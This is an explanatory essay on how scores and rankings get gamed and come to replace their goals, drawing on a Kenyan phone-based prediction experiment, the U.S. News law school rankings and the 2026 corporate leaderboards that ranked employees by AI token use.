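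Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income or scored well on an intelligence test. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could record their normal phone use. In others the app paid for a single randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, and the responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change.

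Sending texts was very easy to change, making calls was harder, and receiving calls was harder still. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary lasso rule or to a "strategy-robust" rule that accounted for the measured difficulty of changing each behavior. They also varied whether people saw the formula. One message that showed it, reproduced in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), offered 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. For income, the lasso rule had relied much more on the number of texts sent, which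 is easy to change.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, given their real characteristics. Across all the predicted characteristics, the lasso rule's error was $3.78 when people could not see the formula and $4.64 when they could, a rise of 23 per cent. The robust rule had an error of $4.13 when people could see its formula, 9.3 per cent above that of the hidden lasso rule. The difference between the two visible rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, put the two increases at 17 and 6 per cent, so I would trust the ordering of the rules more than the exact figures.

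The experiment is limited evidence about lending. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income and intelligence, so even the secret rule was not accurate. The robust rule also depended on weeks of paid trials to measure costs. A cheaper substitute, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to such payments, worked only moderately well. The costs implied by the guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs.

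People also gamed the rules less effectively than the theory assumes. The researchers' model predicted an error of $7.78 for the transparent lasso rule, but the actual error was $4.64. When participants could not see the formula, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when they could. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which also found that people's manipulation differs substantially from what a perfectly rational person would do. Models that assume applicants calculate perfectly may therefore overestimate the damage, at least while the stakes are a few dollars and the rules are new.

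### When the response is real improvement

All these models treat any change people make to their features as gaming. But a student who studies because an exam counts towards admission learns more, and a borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score owes less. A university or a lender might welcome these responses.

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes improvement, in which people raise their real qualification by changing a feature that causes the outcome, from gaming, in which they change a feature that doesn't. For example, buying books that no one reads doesn't help a child's schoolwork, even if owning books predicts it well.

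In the earlier example, with a slope of 0.8 and a c of 1, people raise the first feature by 0.8, so their scores rise by 0.64. If each unit of that feature raises the true outcome by d, their outcomes rise by 0.8d. If d is 0, the whole rise in the score is inflation. If d is 0.2, the outcome improves by 0.16, a quarter of the rise in the score. If d is 0.8, the outcome also rises by 0.64, so the score stays accurate and subtracting 0.64 to correct for gaming would underrate everybody. The reversed ranking would also be largely genuine in that case, because the applicant who found it easier to improve would have overtaken the other. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies this favourable case, in which a published rule changes people's features but not the relationship between features and outcomes.

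A good prediction does not reveal d, because a feature and an outcome may share a cause, as the grades in Manheim's two statistics courses do. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (*On the strength of goodhart's law*) include such common causes among the structures that can separate a proxy from a goal when a model ignores causation. A designer could use only features known to cause the outcome, but Björkegren and colleagues note that this can make predictions less accurate, since many useful predictors are not causes.

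The case for publishing a scoring formula also depends on whether the behavior that raises a score improves the outcome. In Kenya, where making more calls would not raise anyone's income, publishing the formula only made predictions worse. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* reports that Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod showed in 2020 that transparency can benefit the decision-maker when the behavior does improve the outcome.

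Scoring people on a causal feature is not enough to encourage real improvement if they can raise its recorded value more easily through exam tricks or similar manipulation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve or manipulate their features. It finds that a firm may want to push unqualified applicants towards improvement but let qualified applicants manipulate their visible features when these are too weak to get them accepted, since the manipulation then corrects a mistake in the proxy.

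### A general account of proxy failure

Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) that cases like these share a mechanism with others far outside human institutions. Whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, they argue, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and some people bred rats to collect it. They apply the same argument to reward signals in the brain and to peahens, which choose peacocks by their tails. They accept that the proxy often fails only partially.

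Other forces can outweigh the pressure that scoring creates, so the claim that it pulls people away from the goal is hard to test without an account of how strong the pressure is and what opposes it. Hennessy and Goodhart's model gives such an account for linear scores, based on how much the score changes with each feature and how costly the feature is to manipulate. The direction of the pressure is also less certain than the general claim suggests. When a feature causes the outcome, rewarding it can move people towards the goal. Björkegren and colleagues note that gaming can even improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are the ones the decision-maker wants. A peacock's tail may work this way, if only a healthy bird can grow a large one.

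The comparison with biology also raises the question of whose goal the proxy fails to serve. The Hanoi authorities had a goal they could have stated, which was to have fewer rats. A peahen has no stated goal, so biologists supply one, usually the number of surviving offspring, and judge the peacock's tail as a proxy for that. Schools and governments have no such agreed standard, so people can agree on how everyone responded to a measure and still disagree about whether it failed.

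## How rankings remake what they rank: Espeland and Sauder

Since 1990, the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has published an annual ranking of American law schools. Applicants use it to choose where to study, and universities use it to judge their deans. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined its effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They set out to explain reactivity, the change in people's behaviour when they are measured, which researchers usually treat as a nuisance because it distorts results, as when a survey changes the opinions it is meant to record.

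Espeland and Sauder relied mainly on 136 interviews with people at law schools, including deans, professors and admissions staff. Law schools suited the question because the ranking was fairly new. Espeland recalls in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) that long-serving staff could still describe how their schools had worked before it.

The formula at the time had four parts. Reputation, which the magazine measured by surveying academics, lawyers and judges, counted for 40 per cent. Selectivity counted for 25 per cent, and half of that came from new students' median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Placement, meaning graduates' jobs and their results in the bar exam for licensing lawyers, counted for 20 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent was for faculty resources, such as the number of students per teacher, spending and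 the library.

### How a ranking makes itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Espeland and Sauder argue that rankings work similarly. Two schools may be equally good, but if the formula places one slightly higher, people treat it as better, and over time it becomes better by the formula's standards.

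Rankings change schools most directly through applicants. One pair of elite schools often admitted the same people, who tended to prefer one of the two. When the schools changed places in the ranking, the preference reversed. A school that attracts more of these applicants enrols students with higher test scores, and those scores count towards its next rank. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) also found statistical evidence that a school's rank affected how many people applied, how strong they were, and how many of those admitted chose to come.

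Rankings can also shape later rankings through the magazine's reputation survey, which asks people to rate nearly 200 schools. Nobody knows that many well, so someone rating an unfamiliar school may go by where they remember it ranking last year. The law professor Jeffrey Stake calls this an "echo effect", because the ranking the magazine publishes each spring comes back in the opinions it collects for the next one.

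When reputation ratings repeat a school's past scores, the effective weights in the formula differ from the published ones. Suppose reputation makes up 40 per cent of the overall score, and each reputation rating is half the school's overall score from the year before and half independent opinion. Once the scores have settled, independent opinion determines only 25 per cent of the result and the other components determine 75 per cent, although the published weights are still 40 and 60. The repetition also makes the benefit of misreporting last longer. A school that adds 10 points to its overall score by misreporting a figure would keep 2 of them the following year, even if it then reported honestly.

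Budgets can have the same effect. In *Rating the rankings* (2009), a shorter article for general readers, Espeland and Sauder report that universities use rankings to allocate money and reward or dismiss administrators. If a university gives more money to a school that has risen in the rankings, the school can hire more teachers, which improves its score for faculty resources.

Finally, schools conform to the formula by dropping or shrinking activities it leaves out and expanding the ones it counts, so they come to resemble the kind of law school it rewards. This can happen without anyone holding a false belief. A dean may think the formula is foolish and still follow it, because applicants, alumni and the university's president will act on the ranking. One dean told Espeland and Sauder that almost every decision now began with asking how it would affect the ranking.

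### Turning schools into points on one scale

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale, as prices do for goods. The ranking does this for a school's standing among judges, its students' test scores and the size of its library, which have no natural unit in common. The magazine expresses each as a number, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the schools by their totals.

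Ranking makes a great deal of information easy to use, but only by leaving most of it out. A single rank does not show whether a school did badly because its graduates failed the bar exam or because professors elsewhere had never heard of it. It also omits the context that would explain a figure, such as a low LSAT median at a school that may have one because its mission is to train people from groups the legal profession had long excluded. Espeland points out that the magazine used one algorithm for all schools, when it could have sorted them by mission, and that schools with a distinctive mission lost places for pursuing it.

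Rankings turn differences of kind into differences of degree. Before the ranking, someone might have described one school as good for public-service law and another as good for corporate practice. Afterwards, they were 38th and 52nd. The ranking also compares every school precisely with every other, including schools it had never competed with. Because rank is relative, a school can improve and still fall if others improve faster. Espeland and Sauder note that a tenth of a point on one criterion can change a school's rank. Administrators know that such gaps come from the method of measurement, but they cannot ignore them if applicants take them seriously.

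Commensuration also directs attention. Sauder describes the pressure in university meetings to settle on a number and move on, because nothing would get done if people reopened the question of what it contains. In the same conversation, Espeland says that the 2007 account gave too little weight to this side of the process, in which numbers help create what they measure. For example, there was no "38th-best law school" until someone calculated the rankings, and a dean could then lose a job because of that rank.

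### Money, work and gaming

The 2007 study groups the consequences under the redistribution of resources, the redefinition of work, and gaming.

Much of the money law schools spent on improving their rank went to scholarships. Schools offered more to applicants with high LSAT scores, who raised the school's median, and less to those in financial need. They also paid for publicity aimed at people who fill in the reputation survey. According to Espeland and Sauder, many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures that they mailed only to staff at other law schools. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean put them directly in the recycling. Administrators thought the money would do more good as salaries, scholarships or lower fees, but feared that their school would fall in the rankings if it alone stopped.

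The rankings also changed jobs inside the schools. Careers staff, who had spent their time advising students and meeting employers, now spent much of it tracking down every last graduate, since a graduate whose job status was unknown might lower the placement figure. Some felt torn between telling students to wait for a better offer and telling them to accept the first one in time for the annual count. Admissions staff had less freedom to back an unusual applicant with a weak score. Sauder says people in these posts knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low.

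Schools also gamed the figures. Some encouraged or required professors to take their leave in the spring, because the magazine used the autumn student–teacher ratio. Others moved admitted students with low scores into part-time or evening programmes, which the selectivity figures excluded.

The best numerical evidence concerns misreporting. In 1995, 29 of 177 law schools gave the magazine a higher median LSAT score than they gave the American Bar Association, which accredits them, and 13 did so a year later. Honest mistakes might explain a few of these cases. The comparison was possible only because both organisations had asked for the same figure, so it can't show whether schools misreported other parts of the formula.

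### When a measure becomes more accurate

Gaming is a familiar form of Goodhart's problem, in which the figure stops tracking the quality it stood for. Conformity can make the figure more accurate, because the school changes to match what the ranking measures. A law school might teach working adults in the evening and admit them largely on their experience. A ranking based on test scores would describe it badly at first, placing it near the bottom although it served its students well. If, over ten years, the school moved its scholarships to high scorers, closed the evening programme and hired more research professors, it would become a middling conventional law school. Its middling rank would then be correct, but the working adults would have nowhere to study.

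The usual test of a proxy, how well it agrees with what it measures, therefore cannot detect this kind of harm and may count it as a success. Esposito and Stark (2019), in *What's Observed in a Rating?*, raise the same difficulty about ratings that try to predict the future. A prediction may come true because it was right or because the thing being rated adjusted to it. A related confusion arises in the reputation survey when the ranking partly shapes professors' opinions, which then seem to confirm it.

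Conforming to a ranking can improve a school. Few people would object if a ranking led a complacent school to help more of its students pass the bar exam. To call conformity harmful, one needs a view of what law schools are for that does not come from the ranking formula. Espeland and Sauder draw theirs from the people they interviewed, who valued variety, professional judgement and aid for students in need. Someone who thinks law schools exist to get people into good jobs could accept all their findings and be less troubled by them.

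### How strong the evidence is

Interviews are good evidence of how people understood their situation and why they made particular choices, but weaker evidence of how large the ranking's effects were. Deans who dislike the ranking have a reason to blame it for unpopular decisions, and tuition, student debt and competition for jobs were changing over the same years. Some schools also refused to take part. Espeland recalls people who called the project fantastic but would not let the researchers study their own school. It is hard to guess in which direction these refusals biased the results.

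Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, used data bought from the magazine to test whether a school's rank affected what different groups did later. They found significant effects on the academics and lawyers who answer the magazine's surveys and on applicants, especially for lower-ranked schools. Rank may also have had some influence on tuition outside the top 40. Employers did not seem to respond in either the salaries they paid or the share of graduates they hired. Rankings therefore appear to be self-fulfilling through their effects on some groups but not others.

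The argument is weakest on reputation. In 1998, the law professor Richard Schmalbeck found that law schools' reputations barely moved even though their ranks did. ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* reports on an article by three law professors who found little movement between segments of the hierarchy since the 1920s. They also concluded that schools competed for position, sometimes in ways critics now deplore, long before US News existed.

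Recent figures also suggest that academics don't mostly copy the overall ranking when they score law schools' reputations. Harvard ranked between fourth and sixth each year from 2023 to 2026. Yet TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) reports that academics still gave it 4.7 out of 5, level with Yale and behind only Stanford. Berkeley scored 4.5 despite ranking 16th overall.

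The echo should be strongest for the schools people know least about, because professors everywhere have an opinion of Harvard that doesn't come from a magazine, but few have one about the 120th school. Stake and Alexeev's results roughly fit this version of the theory. It is better than replying that an echo keeps a hierarchy stable and that the theory therefore predicts stability. That reply would make the theory hard to refute, because both movement and the lack of it would count in its favour.

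*The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) offers a more direct challenge. Frye and Ryan measured each school's attractiveness by the test scores and undergraduate grades of the students who enrolled, and compared changes in rank with changes in this measure a year later. If applicants follow the ranking, the two should rise and fall together, but the correlation was at best very weakly positive and often weakly negative. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants now have better information and are largely indifferent to a change in rank.

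Their measure has a drawback, however, because schools can influence it. A school that drops ten places can spend more on scholarships for high scorers and enrol a class with the same median as before. The data would then show no response to the fall, although applicants had responded and the school had paid to win them back. Applicants may also look at a school's general position and ignore annual changes, which would be sensible if the changes are mostly noise. So the finding is good evidence against the idea that every small movement in rank matters to students, but it is not good evidence that rankings no longer affect how schools spend.

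The ranking has also done some good. Law school is expensive, and most applicants have no first-hand knowledge of their options. Before the magazine first ranked law schools in 1987, they had little reliable information about schools outside their own region. Espeland and Sauder set out the case that rankings make schools answerable to outsiders such as alumni, employers and legislators, and show schools where they are weak. These benefits have to be weighed against the brochures and the lost need-based aid, but neither side has put figures on both the benefits and the harms.

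Rankings do not harm all schools equally. Business schools are covered by half a dozen prominent rankings that use different methods, so a fall in any one is less serious, and a school can build its reputation around the ranking that best suits its approach. Espeland and Sauder found that business schools had more autonomy than law schools as a result. Among law schools, the richest and most famous could ignore incentives that others had to follow.

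### The withdrawals and the new formula

In 2021 Espeland said she saw no sign of anything disrupting the rankings. Deans had tried to resist, but they could not control which information applicants used. In effect, applicants, who were among the least powerful people in legal education, were forcing the most powerful to comply.

On 16 November 2022 Yale, which had come first every year, announced that it would stop supplying data. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings*, its dean, Heather Gerken (2022), wrote that the magazine effectively counted graduates as unemployed if they were on Yale's own public-interest fellowships or studying for further degrees, and that it ignored loan forgiveness when it calculated student debt. Because test scores and grades made up a fifth of the ranking, millions of dollars in scholarships went to the highest scorers instead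 of the neediest students. Gerken added that only Harvard and Yale still gave aid based entirely on need.

Harvard Law School withdrew the same day for similar reasons. It also criticised the magazine's debt measure, because a school can lower its students' average debt either by giving generous aid or by admitting people rich enough not to borrow. Stanford followed two days later. GW Today's *Controversy Disrupts U.S. News Law School Rankings* reported that more than 40 schools had said they would stop supplying data.

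These letters describe the same redirection of money that Espeland and Sauder had reported 15 years earlier. The deans were arguing against the ranking and probably knew the research, so their letters are not independent confirmation. The letters also show how uneven the pressure was. Yale had kept its fellowships and need-based aid and still come first every year, so it could criticise the ranking at little risk.

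The magazine replied on 2 January 2023 in a letter to deans, which appears in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023). It would rank every school, cooperating or not, using data that the American Bar Association already requires schools to publish. It would give less weight to reputation and more to graduates' outcomes. It would also give full credit for further study and for long-term, full-time fellowships that a school funds itself, provided the work uses a law degree. Loan forgiveness and need-based aid would take longer to address. According to Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*, Gerken said that seeing how the magazine made its decisions had "only cemented" Yale's decision to withdraw.

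The 2026 weights, which Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) lists in full, are very different from those Espeland and Sauder studied.

| Part of the formula | 2007 study | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% |
| Graduates' jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

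Changing the weights can reverse the order of two schools even if neither school changes. In a simplified example, one school scores 90 out of 100 for reputation, 80 for selectivity, 60 for outcomes and 70 for resources, while another scores 60, 65, 90 and 60. The first leads by 78.5 to 67.3 under the old weights, but the second leads by 77.9 to 70.2 under the new ones. In *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, law professor Donald Tobin (2024) noted that several schools had moved more than 15 places in one year and doubted that their teaching had changed much. Frye and Ryan suspect that the magazine wanted more movement, because schools have no reason to worry about a ranking that never changes.

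Test scores and grades now make up 9 per cent of the formula, so a school gains less by bidding for high scorers. It gains much more from employment and bar results, which puts more pressure on the careers offices that were already chasing graduates for their job details. Whether this helps students depends on how schools respond. They could raise their bar results by teaching better, which would be a real improvement, or by rejecting applicants who might fail the exam, which would recreate the old problem.

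In April 2026 Yale lost first place for the first time. Stanford, which had shared the position since 2023, now holds it alone, and Yale is tied for second with Chicago. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists about 60 schools that withheld data in 2023 and about 40 that did in 2025, though some of the less prominent ones may just not have answered. Neither Stanford nor Yale had resumed supplying data by 2025, and Chicago was the only top-ten school not on that year's list. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that 157 of 198 schools answered the latest survey. It also reports that 58 per cent of admissions officers told the test-preparation company Kaplan that the rankings had lost some prestige in recent years, compared with 62 per cent in 2025 and 51 per cent in 2023.

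The withdrawals changed the formula but did not end the ranking. Esposito and Stark's theory helps explain why. They argue that people consult rankings mainly because everyone else can see them too, rather than because they think them accurate. A ranking gives an applicant a fair idea of what employers and other applicants are looking at. On this view, neither proof of flaws nor a boycott does much to weaken a ranking as long as people expect others to keep reading it. The schools themselves keep reading it. In October 2026, Josh Moody's *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* described a wave of press releases from colleges celebrating their place in the magazine's wider rankings, even where they had slipped.

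The boycott had little effect partly because law schools' data were public anyway. In 2026, by contrast, New York State did not give the magazine its high schools' results in Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level work, and several of the top-ranked schools in the Buffalo area fell thousands of places, as Michael Wooten reported in *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* (2026). Withholding data can therefore leave a ranking almost unchanged or make it meaningless for the schools concerned, depending on what other data the ranker can find.

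### From rankings to algorithmic scores

Espeland and Sauder studied organisations that could see their rank, so applying their account to the scores that algorithms give people requires inference. Commensuration is the easiest part to apply, because a credit or risk score also puts unlike cases on one scale and discards the circumstances that would explain them. For example, a low income means something different for a medical student than for someone who has just lost a job.

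Algorithmic scores can also be self-fulfilling, often in fewer steps than rankings. A law school's rank affects the school only after thousands of applicants, professors and administrators have reacted to it, whereas a lender can act on a score directly. If the lender charges people with low scores more interest, some of them will default because of the extra cost, and its records will then seem to show that the score was right. Researchers study such loops formally under the name "performative prediction". As with the law school that came to deserve its rank, checking the score against later outcomes will not reveal the damage.

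Conformity and gaming depend on people knowing what the score rewards. Law schools knew the published weights and employed staff to work on each figure. Many people do not know that a score exists, let alone what is in it, and the Kenyan participants who could not see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. The public also cannot use a hidden score as a shared point of reference in Esposito and Stark's sense. Hidden scores should therefore cause less of the anxious competition that Espeland and Sauder found, although public ones, such as the star ratings of drivers or restaurants, may cause a good deal of it.

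Competition for places is also specific to rankings. One law school can rise only if another falls, whereas a lender with enough money can approve everyone whose score passes its threshold. When places are limited, as in university admissions, a score works much more like a ranking.

However, secrecy makes it harder to object. Yale and Harvard could read the magazine's formula and publicly criticize the parts that worked against their fellowships. Within seven weeks, the magazine had agreed to change some of those parts. A borrower who gets a low score from a hidden model usually can't see the formula and lacks the standing to challenge it in the same way.

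## How a metric takes the place of the goal in people's minds

A law school dean can follow the ranking formula while thinking it foolish, and still know what a law school is for. Another dean may have come to believe that a better school means a higher-ranked one. Both move scholarships to high scorers, so an outsider would struggle to tell them apart. But if the incentives changed, for instance because other people stopped caring about rank, probably only the first dean would stop chasing it.

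Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, finds a similar contrast in *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder's later book on the law school rankings. He thinks perverse incentives can explain what administrators did, but that the ranking changed applicants more deeply. Before the ranking existed, choosing a school often led applicants to reflect on what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that most now seemed to care about rank directly. They took it for granted that they should go to the "best" school and that they could tell which one that was from the ranking.

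### What counts as value capture

Nguyen sets three conditions for value capture. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they don't adapt it. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a shorter definition, ending "the simplified version takes over", from an interview he gave around the release of his book *The Score*.

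Most ordinary uses of numbers don't meet the requirement that the metric dominate. Someone who spends too long at a laptop and wants to feel less clumsy might aim for a daily step count, because it is easier to act on than a vague wish to be healthy. If they check after a few months whether they feel better, and would drop the target if they didn't, they still control the proxy. Nguyen contrasts this with two friends of his relative who wore Fitbit step counters on a long holiday in Europe. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

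A metric can capture people without changing what they say they value. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge her articles by their citations and journal rank, and write more like the ones that scored well. Nguyen calls this application capture, and suspects it is as common as the wholesale kind, in which someone who chose a career for joy ends up caring only about the money.

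### Porter on numbers that travel

Nguyen argues that institutional metrics make poor personal values even when they are good metrics. He starts from the historian Theodore Porter, who asks in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why governments and managers came to prefer quantified justifications. Porter answers that a distant official can use a number without knowing much about the place it came from, because somebody has already removed the details that only local people would understand. A description in words may be more informative, but readers need background knowledge to interpret it, and nobody can add descriptions together.

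Standardised measures leave out local knowledge, as old English land units show. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so a hide in a fertile river valley was smaller than one on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide would give them roughly equal livings, whereas ten acres each might leave one soldier comfortable and another hungry. The hide is the better measure for this purpose, but only people who know the soil, weather and wild game can say how big one is. A central office can't administer it, and Porter argues that the move to centralised government therefore favoured the acre.

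School grades involve the same trade-off. A teacher can use written comments to tell a future nurse one thing and a future lawyer another. An admissions officer cannot sort a thousand sets of comments, but can sort a thousand grade averages in seconds. According to the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whom Nguyen cites, administrators and employers were the ones who most wanted grades that were easy to read.

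If Porter is right, better statistics cannot repair the loss, because institutions couldn't use a measure that restored the detail. *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen, 2024) makes this point about cost-benefit analysis. Planners can readily find figures for how a new overpass would speed up traffic and bring businesses downtown, but they will find it much harder to quantify what living beside the overpass would be like.

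Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the trade-off exists only for data pooled from many people in many settings, and that data about one person in one setting can keep its context. This is true of a diary or a doctor's notes, but less true of a step counter, which records one person's movements in a unit the manufacturer chose for everybody.

### Why people adopt the reduced version

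An academic could report citation counts to the university and otherwise ignore them, but Nguyen offers several reasons why people often come to care about such numbers. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe claims that are easy to process, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant such as a clear typeface, and numbers are easy to process because everyone is familiar with them. Like games, metrics also give people the pleasure of knowing exactly what to do and how well they have done it. When a whole profession adopts the same metric, its members no longer have to explain why their own work is worth doing.

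These mechanisms are plausible, but research on typefaces is about what people believe, so it only indirectly supports a claim about what they come to want.

Nguyen argues that the harm is a bad fit between the metric and the person. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how their lives go when they pursue them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then aimed to climb interesting routes as gracefully as he could, and began to enjoy it. Someone captured by the standard scale never makes that adjustment. They also can't adjust the metric itself, and Nguyen compares their position to clicking "accept" on a software licence, which they can only accept or reject as a whole.

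This argument holds even when no one has been tricked or forced. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and Nguyen accepts that the trade-off may be worthwhile. He also thinks some aims, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, need a precise, shared target. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on a large scale and keep others for small communities or for themselves. The difficulty is keeping the large-scale values from spreading into those smaller spheres.

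### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have studied a narrower mistake that they can test in a laboratory. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named this mistake surrogation, the tendency of managers to act as though a measure were the construct it represents. Suppose a hotel chain wants loyal guests and measures loyalty with a survey. A manager who surrogates will spend the budget on getting contented guests to fill in the survey, and will sincerely believe this makes guests more loyal. A manager who is gaming the survey might spend the money the same way, but would know that it doesn't make guests more loyal. Surrogation is therefore a mistake about what the number means, while value capture can happen without any false belief.

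Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, the idea that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether guests are loyal might answer with the survey score instead. In two experiments, the researchers compared managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim with managers whose pay depended on several. As they had predicted, surrogation was more common with a single measure. One likely reason is that when measures disagree, managers remember that none of them is the real aim.

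Incentives are a simpler explanation for this pattern. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* sets out economists' standard view that employees put their effort into whatever the firm rewards and neglect the rest. A manager paid on one measure would then concentrate on it, and a manager paid on several would spread the effort, even if both knew what the measures left out. To demonstrate surrogation, an experiment has to show managers favouring the measure when they have nothing to gain from doing so.

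Later experiments have extended this work. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, looked at organisational culture alongside pay. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes an experiment in which managers could modify their own measures as needs changed. This reduced surrogation and improved their decisions about investing in innovation, particularly when the business environment was changing fast.

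So having a say in the measures seems to help, but it can't remove the pressure that Porter described. Nguyen once joined colleagues from across his university's humanities departments to defend them against budget cuts. In his slightly fictionalised account, the group chose its own targets, which were to increase the number of humanities posts by 5 per cent and the representation of people of colour among the staff by 20 per cent. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but the group left it out because a changing set of representatives could not have tracked it over the years. Nguyen calls the risk in such cases value swamping, where the targets a large group can agree on crowd out its members' subtler aims.

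### Ranking employees by how much AI they use

In early 2026, several technology companies treated heavy use of AI as a sign of a good employee. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads or writes, each about three-quarters of a word. Nvidia's chief executive said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. People called the pursuit of high token counts "tokenmaxxing".

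A Meta employee built a leaderboard of AI token use called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their counts. The top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, citing the leak of its data.

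Amazon's version, a leaderboard called Kirorank, scored employees on their use of the company's coding tool, Kiro. Some employees had agents do pointless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon had told staff that the usage counts would not affect their performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several feared managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon maintains that the leaderboard was an unapproved employee project and that it does not treat AI use as a performance metric. It closed the leaderboard in May.

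The companies then tried to limit their bills. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, and according to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart have capped staff use. The practice may have been less common than news coverage suggested. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, spoke to more than 50 business customers and concluded that reports about companies like Meta and Uber were overstated and reflected poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere. They did find employees working around the new caps, so staff were gaming the token limit too.

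Amazon still uses token counts and lines of code, although its new guidance for software engineers in October called them "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and warned against making them targets. Amazon also said that such measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. It asks managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users, and to find out whether the heaviest produce more and why the lightest don't use it more. Engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task should document the reason. This is close to what Nguyen means by using a proxy under control, although an engineer whose manager has just asked about a low count may not see how this differs from having a target.

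Most of what employees did on these boards looks like gaming, since people who run an agent on a meaningless task to look busy know that the task is meaningless. The executives are better candidates for surrogation because they took tokens as evidence of productivity. But they also had other reasons to favor heavy token use. Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, and Meta's chief technology officer defended his best engineer's enormous token bill by saying that the engineer was five to ten times more productive.

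### Whether values change or only behaviour

Clear scores can protect people. An applicant without connections may do better with an exam than with an interviewer who prefers people like himself, and an employee whom the manager dislikes can point to a sales figure. Nguyen worries, with reason, that excessive trust in numbers silences people who can't put what they know into numerical form, but numbers also help people whom nobody would otherwise believe. This is a good reason to have metrics, but not to adopt them as one's own values. A student can use a grade to prove her ability without making grades the point of her education, though this is presumably harder if her scholarship depends on the grade.

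*Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply in MIT Sloan Management Review to an article that Tayler co-wrote, argues that critics blame metrics for managers' failings, and compares this to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The comparison is imperfect because managers' pay can depend on their metrics, while drivers aren't paid according to their speedometer readings.

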